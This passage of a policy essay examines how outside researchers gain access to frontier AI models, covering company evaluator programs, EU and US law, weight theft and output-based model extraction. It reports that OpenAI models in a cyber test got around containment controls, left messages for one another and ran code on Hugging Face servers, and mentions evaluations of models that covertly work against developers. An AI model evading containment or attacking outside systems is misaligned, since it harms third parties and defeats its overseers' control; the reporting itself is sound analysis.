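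METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment, whereas Anthropic's October announcement limited redactions to a few categories. METR started the work two months before the announcement, so later reports will be a better test of how narrow those categories are in practice.

A parliamentary committee in Britain asked for the unredacted report. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, writing that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic itself decided what to keep secret, whereas a public agency made that decision in the European medicines cases.

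The public still learned something from the arrangement that black-box testing could not have revealed. In August Anthropic had published a report saying that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version, which METR had read, put the central estimate just below two and added that it seemed plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

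### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the scope of each agreement at length, and two of the assessors have published some of their own terms.

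| Assessor | Subject | Access | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some employees | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitors planned | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
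| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests are any good | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts | Six weeks, one public report |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only one of the four whose assignment centres on a model's internals. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. So an outsider now has white-box access to OpenAI's models, but its main job is to help OpenAI fix them.

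The publication terms are better than those in the 2025 contracts. According to Mowshowitz's account of Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work an essential part of the pilot.

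Information from conversations with employees is harder to use, because Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't attest, Apollo may report that it refused. For example, if an employee casually mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can investigate the claim but can't publish it until one of those conditions is met.

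Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the frankest of these documents, stating that the access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

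Transluce will be able to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids it to publish results about such models. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, this ban keeps the most important findings from the public. The full report does at least go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as well as to OpenAI.

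Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the scopes were very narrow, only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem quietly.

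Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The company fired him and two other employees working on safety that autumn. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop. As a fired employee, he isn't a neutral witness, but Transluce's description of its access supports his point.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of the promise. Both judgements seem right, and the second follows partly from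 the first, because a company that acts voluntarily can also decide how much of its promise to keep.

### Why developers want to choose

Anthropic's main argument for choosing evaluators is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help attackers, and some, such as details of training and computing power, would help competitors. A few trusted people can review this information and tell everyone else their conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators need to understand how tests go wrong, for example when a model pretends to share its trainers' aims.

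Most outsiders lack the resources to do some kinds of safety research. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal could achieve. The company says that few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat this. It instead asked outside experts to review the method, and changed the final procedure in response to their comments. A university group with a legal right of access but no computing budget could not have done the experiment itself.

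Security may be the best reason for developers to limit access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR's updates nonetheless report that in 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But if attackers can steal a key from an organisation this careful, a developer can reasonably worry about giving access to several hundred university departments.

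These are good reasons to require expertise, independence and security from anyone who gets deep access, but they don't explain why the developer should judge who has them. A regulator or an accrediting body could apply Anthropic's two criteria to applicants Anthropic has never met, and could let OpenAI object to a particular person on security grounds. Computing costs are a problem for whoever funds the research, and working on the developer's own machines reduces the risk of theft.

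### Invited evaluators and the people exceptions serve

Copyright's research exceptions mostly set eligibility by who the users are, as Article 3 of the EU directive does, or by what they are doing, as Britain's section 29A does. They don't let a publisher review a historian's proposal first to check whether her book will criticize its novelists.

The developers' programs look more like the Copyright Office's Class 3 exemption, which leaves a university free to turn outsiders away. But OpenAI has a large stake in what Apollo finds out about the company, while the historian's university has none in what a visiting sociologist finds out about drinking in postwar novels.

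There isn't much evidence that developers choose evaluators for being lenient. Anthropic gave METR six desks five months after METR publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports. But case reports come only from arrangements that both sides accepted. An evaluator that rejected the terms has no report to publish, and a company that refuses every evaluator doesn't appear in any. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI volunteered to let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence, and could then approve which of that evidence appeared in public. The developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer, so studies of volunteers provide little evidence about them.

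METR is also unusually well funded for an evaluator. It has secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can turn down developers' money and survive losing access to one company's models. A postdoctoral researcher whose next three papers depend on an account with one company is more vulnerable, and may soften a finding without anyone asking her to.

The university group would need an invitation to study a closed model's activations, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a public process that entitles it to one. Apart from the government institutes that test some models before release, the people with deep access belong to a few organisations. The two teams whose size is public, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, have twelve members in total.

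Whether twelve people or a few dozen are enough depends on the task. To check a company's claims about its own risks, a small expert team with good access may do better than a hundred outsiders with poor access, and the August report is an example. Science also needs other people to repeat the work. When Anthropic announced its program, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Article 3 lets a university keep the copies it mined so that its results can be verified. But when METR's staff leave Anthropic's offices, the evidence stays there, and a second group that doubts their estimate needs Anthropic's permission to check it.

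## Laws in force: what exceptions and access duties have produced

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who can examine the internals of their models, but laws have begun to take some decisions about access away from companies. Copyright's research exceptions have existed long enough for economists to measure their effects, and countries with broader exceptions seem to publish more research. Duties to give access are much newer. Under European Union law, independent researchers can request data from platforms, but only officials and the experts they appoint can demand access to an AI model. The new American state laws don't give independent researchers access to models either.

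### Whether exceptions lead to more research

In *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?*, Handke, Guibault and Vallbé counted the journal articles on data mining from 42 large economies between 1992 and 2014. For each year, they classified the countries by whether academics with lawful access to a database also needed the owner's consent to mine it. Data mining was the subject of 0.54 of every thousand research articles in countries that required consent, as nearly all of the EU did at the time, compared with 1.64 in countries that probably didn't, such as the United States.

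The gap remained after the researchers controlled for national income, population, the rule of law and total research output. Among the countries that required consent, those with a stronger rule of law published less mining research, as one would expect if academics there obeyed copyright law.

Part of the difference between 0.54 and 1.64 may, however, reflect the rapid growth of data mining between the 1990s and the 2010s, because several countries joined the permissive group late (Israel in 2008, and South Korea, Canada and China around 2012). The controls include factors that grew over the same period, such as income, but not the year itself. Several of the permissive countries are also unusually strong in computing. The search covered only the exact phrase "data mining", so it would miss a historian's analysis of ten thousand novels if the paper used a different term.

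Countries with an explicit mining exception would be the most useful comparison, but by 2014 only Britain and Japan (which had an exception before its 2019 law) had one. Their six country-years average 0.60, barely above the average for countries that required consent. However, a new exception would take some years to affect what journals publish.

A later version of the study, *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research* (2021), uses quasi-experimental methods to try to separate the effect of a law from other differences between countries. It reaches the same conclusion and adds that the market for mining licences has failed academics. We can infer little from that failure about AI developers, because researchers can easily find them and ask for access.

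Palmedo (2019), in *The Impact of Copyright Exceptions for Researchers on Scholarly Output*, found that countries with robust exceptions published 17 to 22 percent more health research. The effect was larger in poorer countries and in countries where copyright was otherwise strict. This makes the result more believable, because an exception should matter most to people who can't afford the journals and can't safely copy them.

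Flynn and Palmedo (2019), in *The User Rights Database*, scored the copyright laws of 21 countries from 0 to 3 for how much they let people do without permission. After controls for income, population and year, one extra point was associated with about three and a half times as many scholarly papers, a difference far too large to be the effect of copyright law alone. The same method, on only 60 observations, associates an extra point with about thirteen times as much revenue for music publishers, which is an implausible effect for fair use. Countries with open copyright laws evidently have other advantages that the controls miss. Flynn and Palmedo say they haven't proved that opening the law leads directly to more creativity. Their data do support the more modest claim that publishers and film companies haven't visibly suffered in countries with open laws.

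These studies make it likely that exceptions increase research, though how much is very uncertain. This is some evidence for premise 1, that society gains from research that owners would not license. But the studies count articles rather than discoveries, and they don't separate research that owners would have refused to license from research for which clearing the rights was too expensive. The researchers who benefited from a mining exception also already had access to the works, so the results don't show what happens when a law gives researchers access they lacked.

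ILP Lab's *Strengthening research TDM for the AI-era*, an interview study of how the EU's text and data mining exception for research works in practice, found that universities, libraries and publishers are unsure what counts as "lawful access" to works. For example, they don't know whether freely available web pages or a licensed digital collection qualify. The EU is now reviewing the directive that contains the exception. ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies, has asked legislators to at least preserve the exception and not to confuse scientific mining with the training of generative AI.

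### How Article 40 works

The closest working model of compelled access is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. It applies to platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month. A researcher who wants internal data from one of these services goes through five steps.

1. She applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. Her own country's coordinator can make a first assessment, but the decision belongs to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base. For most of the big platforms, that is Ireland.
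2. The coordinator vets her. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, be able to keep the data secure and promise to publish her results free of charge. The data must be necessary for her project, which has to concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children, or the platform's measures against one.
3. The coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request, which specifies the data and a deadline.
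4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on two grounds. It can say that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It has to propose another way of meeting the request.
5. The coordinator decides within 15 days whether to change the request.

So a platform can cite a trade secret as grounds to negotiate but not to refuse access, and a public body makes the final decision. In the developers' own programs, the company decides who gets access and what to redact.

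Step 4 is the weak point. Tech Policy Press's *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that the coordinator and the researcher have little opportunity to check an objection. Platforms publish inventories of their data, but these needn't be complete. If a platform says it never kept the results of an experiment on teenagers' feeds, the researcher would need detailed knowledge of its servers to prove otherwise.

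In July 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that fills in a law. It created an online portal, a mediation procedure and the data inventories, and the system opened that October. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025), the coordinator also sets the conditions of access, taking account of personal data, trade secrets and the security of the service. Under this form of structured access, the regulator might therefore let one researcher download a file and give another only a login to a secure server.

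Hogan Lovells, a law firm, describes a dispute about how precise researchers' data requests should be. Companies fear "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher asks for everything and looks for a question afterwards. Researchers reply that if they must name the exact data, they will never discover a risk nobody has thought of. AI researchers would run into the same dispute. The university group can state its hypothesis about test recognition in a sentence, but a team exploring a model's activations for anything strange would seem to be on a fishing expedition.

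### What Article 40 took from copyright

Article 40 of the DSA takes its definition of a research organisation from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The DSA's preamble widens that definition to include civil society organisations that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission. The wider definition should cover some advocacy groups that the directive may leave out.

Other criteria from copyright law also reappear. The researcher needs a research purpose, may have only the data her project requires and must store it securely. But she doesn't need to have lawful access already, because the coordinator's request creates it. This shows that European legislators can impose a duty to give access that keeps most of the conditions of a research exception but drops prior lawful access, the condition researchers can't meet when a model is closed.

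Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the best practical evidence that copyright's rules can help lawmakers design compelled access, but it is poor evidence that those rules can justify it. The EU imposed the duty on very large services because problems on those services can harm a great many people. A small web forum owes researchers no internal data under Article 40, however valuable their project would be.

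### What Article 40 has produced

Researchers have applied for data through the vetted route but have not yet received any. Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, and AI features were among the risks applicants wanted to study. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) quotes an official as saying that nobody had yet obtained access but that the process was improving after a difficult start.

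Coordinators had not approved anyone by September 16, when Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, gave a talk on the subject. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) includes notes on the talk. Coordinators ask a researcher several rounds of questions before they consider approval. Researchers must also submit a data management plan and a data protection assessment, meet international security standards, and apply separately for each platform. Weller described the platforms' data catalogues as underdeveloped and superficial, so applicants often have to guess what data a platform holds.

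Up to mid-September, the delay was mostly in the vetting. The platforms did lobby hard against the rules, and Weller recalled them arguing that researchers couldn't be trusted with sensitive data that the platforms themselves were selling to customers. But a platform has no request to resist until a coordinator approves the application, and the trade secret objection in step 4 was still untested. A law on access to AI models would need a vetting body with enough staff to decide within months, since developers may retire a model little more than a year after its release.

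Article 40 also has a simpler route for data already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Researchers apply directly to the company, and non-profit groups outside universities can apply too. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, reports that in the first year researchers met inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data.

The Commission has enforced this part. In December 2025 it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. One of the three violations was obstructing researchers who wanted public data. X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves, for instance by scraping, and its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The case took almost two years, and X has challenged the decision in court. The Commission has also opened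 other proceedings and accepted binding commitments from AliExpress.

The difference between the two routes matters more to the argument about AI models than the size of the fine. A regulator could punish X for blocking research on public material, which resembles a ban on enforcing contract terms against researchers. Making companies hand over material that outsiders cannot see requires much more from the regulator, and it had not yet happened in three years of obligations on the largest platforms.

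### ChatGPT joins the list

On August 31, 2026, the Commission put ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules. Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot. The DSA has no category for chatbots, so the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The company must comply by January 2027 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026).

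Suppose the university group's closed model is the one behind ChatGPT. The group could ask for counts of how often the model refused different kinds of hacking requests from ordinary European users, then compare those counts with refusals in its own tests. Black-box access can't provide these numbers because it doesn't let the group see other people's conversations. The group would have to argue that a model that behaves well mainly during tests is a systemic risk, or that the data would show whether OpenAI's safeguards work. Either argument seems possible. Counts would also reveal much less about users than transcripts would.

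The group would have more difficulty getting activations. The DSA never defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by reading the word narrowly, to mean aggregated and anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance. OpenAI could also truthfully say that it doesn't have the data, because its servers compute activations afresh for each reply and it has no reason to store them all. The group needs OpenAI to run an experiment rather than hand over a record, and Article 40 doesn't clearly require that.

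The designation also covers a service the public uses, so it probably doesn't extend to a model that OpenAI runs only inside the company, where some of the risks that worry evaluators arise first.

### The AI Act: officials and the experts they appoint

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, allows much deeper access, but to far fewer people. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that the developer of a general-purpose model must keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is obeying the law.

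If those documents aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk from one of the most capable models, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to cover experiments on activations, although the article doesn't mention them. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

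Outside experts can take part in two ways. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model and ask it to demand information that the panel needs for its work. In each case the Commission decides whether to act. A professor who suspects that a model recognises when it is being tested has no right to apply for access, though she could send her black-box results to the panel and hope that it alerts the Commission.

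Article 78 requires everyone involved, including the appointed experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. It makes an exception for disclosures that EU trade secret law protects, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must guard it against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it.

These rules answer much of the developers' objection to compelled access, but they suit a regulator better than a scientist. An expert who found the pattern inside a model that marks a conversation as a test might not be free to publish the details, and another group could not repeat her experiment. The Commission could order a second evaluation, but it has no particular reason to pay for replication once it has enough evidence to act.

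The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect only four months ago, on August 2, 2026. The AI Office may hold an informal dialogue before it makes a formal demand, and the answers are confidential, so outsiders might not learn for some time that it had used its powers.

### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to independent access. Developers can sign it to help show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

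Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. They also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code lists activations and gradients among the things evaluation teams may need, but only where appropriate.

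The chapter also contains protections similar to the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed. A developer may not retaliate against these evaluators, in court or by technical means, for testing the model or publishing what they find, so long as they follow rules such as leaving users' confidential data alone. The developer normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which required written approval before any publication, seem hard to reconcile with that limit.

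The main weakness is that the developer controls which evaluators are admitted. It sets and applies its own criteria, and the code lets it decide what number is "adequate". A university group that the developer turned down could complain to the AI Office, but it has no procedure like the one in Article 40 for making the developer reconsider. The code does require the criteria to be public, which makes an arbitrary refusal easier to spot.

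### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

American state laws on AI safety mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. LaRoche (2026) explains in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that describes their safety standards.

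Under SB 53, that framework must explain how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the company releases a new model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. If none were, it can comply by saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislators amended their law to follow SB 53 closely, and it also leaves the choice of evaluators to the company.

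Illinois went further and required an annual independent audit, the first outside review of a company's work in any of the three laws. But an auditor isn't an independent researcher. Auditors usually check whether a company has done what its rules require, and they can't switch to a more interesting question partway through the year. Companies also usually choose and pay their auditors.

LaRoche reports that California's legislature passed two more bills in August 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. As first proposed, AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have had state-approved private bodies certify models. Neither proposal would have let researchers demand access, but both bills could increase the supply of qualified outsiders, which would make a later access law easier to run.

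LaRoche mainly criticizes the state laws for making companies report incidents without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence the company must keep. These gaps would also weaken compelled access. If a model broke into another company's servers in March and its developer deleted the logs in April, a researcher who got access in May could study the model but not its actions during the break-in.

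Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 more favourably, as a way to produce evidence for future laws. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish the supporting evidence, and gives government bodies some power to verify it. Ziosi concedes that the state will need a stronger system of outside evaluation. That seems right, because a state agency can compare a company's report with the company's own framework without learning whether the underlying experiment was sound.

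### Washington tests models and limits who can use them

US government scientists have tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 under voluntary agreements. President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes what has followed as a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of mid-October, the administration hadn't published the framework behind it. Conner lists basic questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

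The government has also taken an interest in which outsiders get new models. Anthropic had chosen the organisations that could use Mythos, its model for cybersecurity work, and OpenAI ran a similar program. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that both companies' partner lists now needed government approval. The White House says participation is voluntary, but the two sources behind the original CNBC report dispute this.

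If these reports are right, the federal government is using its influence to restrict access rather than widen it. A developer that wanted to let a foreign university study an unreleased model might have to ask the government first. An access law that bound only developers wouldn't remove that obstacle.

A licensing system might still strengthen the legal case for compelled access, because a developer that receives a real licence is much like Monsanto, which gave up secrecy in return for permission to sell. But Monsanto could read the conditions before it applied, whereas the government hasn't published its framework, so at least a developer's outside critics can't read it.

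### Who gets access under each law

| Law or arrangement | Who gets access | What they can reach | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 40, vetted route | Independent researchers approved by a regulator | Internal data of designated services | 49 applications by May 2026, none approved by mid-September |
| DSA Article 40, public data | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Data already visible on the platform | Uneven access, and a fine for X |
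| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, models and source code | Powers began in August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators who meet the developer's criteria | Capable and less restricted versions of a model, with written reasoning | In place since 2025 for companies that signed |
| California and New York | State agencies, and the public for published documents | Incident reports and safety frameworks | California's law has applied since January 2026 |
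| Illinois | The state and an independent auditor | Incident reports and what the audit requires | Too new to judge |
| US federal arrangements | Government testers and approved partners | Some unreleased models | Framework not public as of October 2026 |

The state and the people it appoints get the deepest access, while researchers who can choose their own questions get only data. To let the university group study activations remotely, a law would have to combine the procedure for admitting researchers in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act with the AI Act's power to compel access to a model. Both exist in EU law, but the Commission had barely begun to use its AI Act power, and no researcher had yet gained access through Article 40.

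These laws are so new that they provide good evidence about procedure but poor evidence about benefits and harms. Under Article 40, a new vetting system ran for more than ten months without approving anyone. The X case showed that a regulator will punish a company for using its terms to block research. Nobody can say whether vetted access leads to important findings. The absence of leaks under the vetted route shouldn't reassure developers, because coordinators hadn't released any data that could leak.

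ChatGPT's designation may provide better evidence. From January 2027, researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data under Article 40, but not the data of rival chatbots that the Commission hasn't designated. If regulators start to approve applications, someone could compare how the amount of published research on ChatGPT and on its rivals changes over the following years. The changes would be more informative than the totals because ChatGPT attracts more attention anyway. This comparison would still only test access to data. A similar one for access to models would require the Commission to publish something about its Article 92 evaluations.

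## Experiments and incidents: the security and misuse objections

Developers worry that if a law gave more researchers access to their models, someone could steal the weights through one of those researchers, or a rival could copy a model by collecting its outputs. They also worry that someone could use the access, or what researchers publish, to do harm. The evidence differs for each risk, and a precaution against one may not protect against another.

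### A leaked book and a leaked model

If hackers stole the historian's ten thousand novels and put them online, publishers would lose sales. The loss would fall on the copyright owners, a court could estimate it, and the owners could still sue anyone who sold the copies.

Leaked weights can hurt people who have no connection with the developer or the researcher. A developer that learns criminals are using its model can close their accounts, add a filter or take the model offline. It can't do any of this to a copy on somebody else's computers, and whoever runs that copy can leave out the filters and train the model to stop refusing. WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared in 2023, is a small example. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that WormGPT's creator started with an open-weight model and claimed to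 have trained it further on confidential data about malware.

Copyright's tests take little account of harm to third parties, because they focus on the market for the work and the interests of its owner. When the Second Circuit considered whether hackers might steal Google's book scans, the people at risk were authors. A law on access to AI models could borrow copyright's security criterion, but it would have to base the required level of security on the harm a stolen model could do to third parties, which varies greatly between models.

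The security objection also gets weaker as a model ages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. After that, a leak of the OpenAI models would give criminals little that they couldn't download anyway. Preventing a leak before then still matters, because it gives people time to repair their software. But a legislature could reasonably allow more access to retired models than to new ones.

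### Theft of the weights

Discussion usually starts with a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company run by one of the researchers, the study identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. It also estimated which attackers could manage each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state programs, and defined five levels of security.

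*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at about level 3. Security at that level should disrupt criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a government with greater resources. This is an outsider's estimate, though it fits Anthropic's safety policy in 2025, which aimed to stop most attackers but not state programs that specifically targeted the company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies whose policies include measures to protect weights, but a policy is weak evidence of how well the measures work.

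Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by April the company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Companies seldom volunteer such admissions, so this is fairly good evidence that weights are hard to protect, even for an organisation with a lot of money and a strong reason to try. Giving a university a copy would create another place to steal the weights from, and probably an easier one.

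The closest precedent is LLaMA, a language model whose files, including the weights, Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues classify this as an accidental exposure, although somebody must have chosen to upload it. The leak is good evidence against giving copies to a large group of researchers on trust. It is less useful for judging how much harm a leak does, because LLaMA was weak by today's standards and Meta published its successor's weights that July.

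Other well-known cases didn't involve weights or researchers. In 2025, the US Justice Department charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software in its AI data centres. He was an insider, so a law barring outside researchers from Google would have made no difference.

On the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord chat started using it, although Anthropic had restricted access to about forty companies. Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They kept using the model, but reportedly not for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its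 core systems. Despite Fortune's headline, the group could use the model but didn't have its weights. Anthropic could therefore shut such a group out once it found the account or system they were using, whereas Meta couldn't recover LLaMA's weights after they leaked.

A security executive told Fortune that thousands of people at those forty companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Developers can fairly cite this as a reason to limit how many people have access. But they already accept some risk of a leak when they share a model with business partners, so the risk that a few dozen researchers would add should be compared with that.

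### Copying a model through its outputs

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an ordinary API account could reveal part of a closed model precisely, so a rival may not need to steal the weights. For less than $20, the researchers recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. They also learned each model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token internally (1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage). They found the exact width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo too, and estimated that its final layer would cost less than $2,000 to recover.

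Nobody can run a model with only its final layer, so extracting it fell far short of stealing the product. But the information was secret, and the researchers obtained it through an interface the companies sold to the public. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the extraction harder. The changes restricted how customers could use output probabilities, which safety researchers need for different purposes.

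Distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers, is a bigger commercial threat. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with a very large number of automated queries. Hurel and colleagues note that the allegation concerns abuse of the API rather than a break-in. The allegation comes from a competitor and is much harder to prove than the theft of a file.

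A model's written reasoning is especially useful for distillation, which is one reason companies hide it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a report from the security firm Xint about a flaw in how OpenAI's service shortened long conversations. The flaw let Xint's researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made copying cheaper.

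None of these cases depended on special access for safety researchers. A law that protected only black-box testing would add little to the risk of copying, because a rival can already open an account. The developer could also still limit a research account to the number of requests the study needs. Deeper access is riskier. Charnock and colleagues warn that output probabilities can expose details of a model's design, and that activations and gradients might let someone reconstruct more of it. An interface that returned all of these, along with raw reasoning, would be more useful to a copyist per request than any interface on sale.

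Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers review researchers' patterns of queries and forbid them to log data in a way that would help with distillation. The logging restriction could conflict with the research, because the university group has to keep its 20,000 requests and the model's replies so that others can check its count of refusals. A ban on using the records to train other models would protect the developer and still let the group keep them.

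### Models that attacked real systems during tests

The best evidence on misuse comes from the summer of 2026, when three organisations found that models in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real people or companies.

OpenAI was testing how well its own models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and had tried to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI, the models got around those controls, left messages for one another and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. A team inside OpenAI had seen signs of similar behaviour in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI found the activity after an alert on July 19. No outside researcher helped cause the incident, so a ban on outside testing wouldn't have prevented it.

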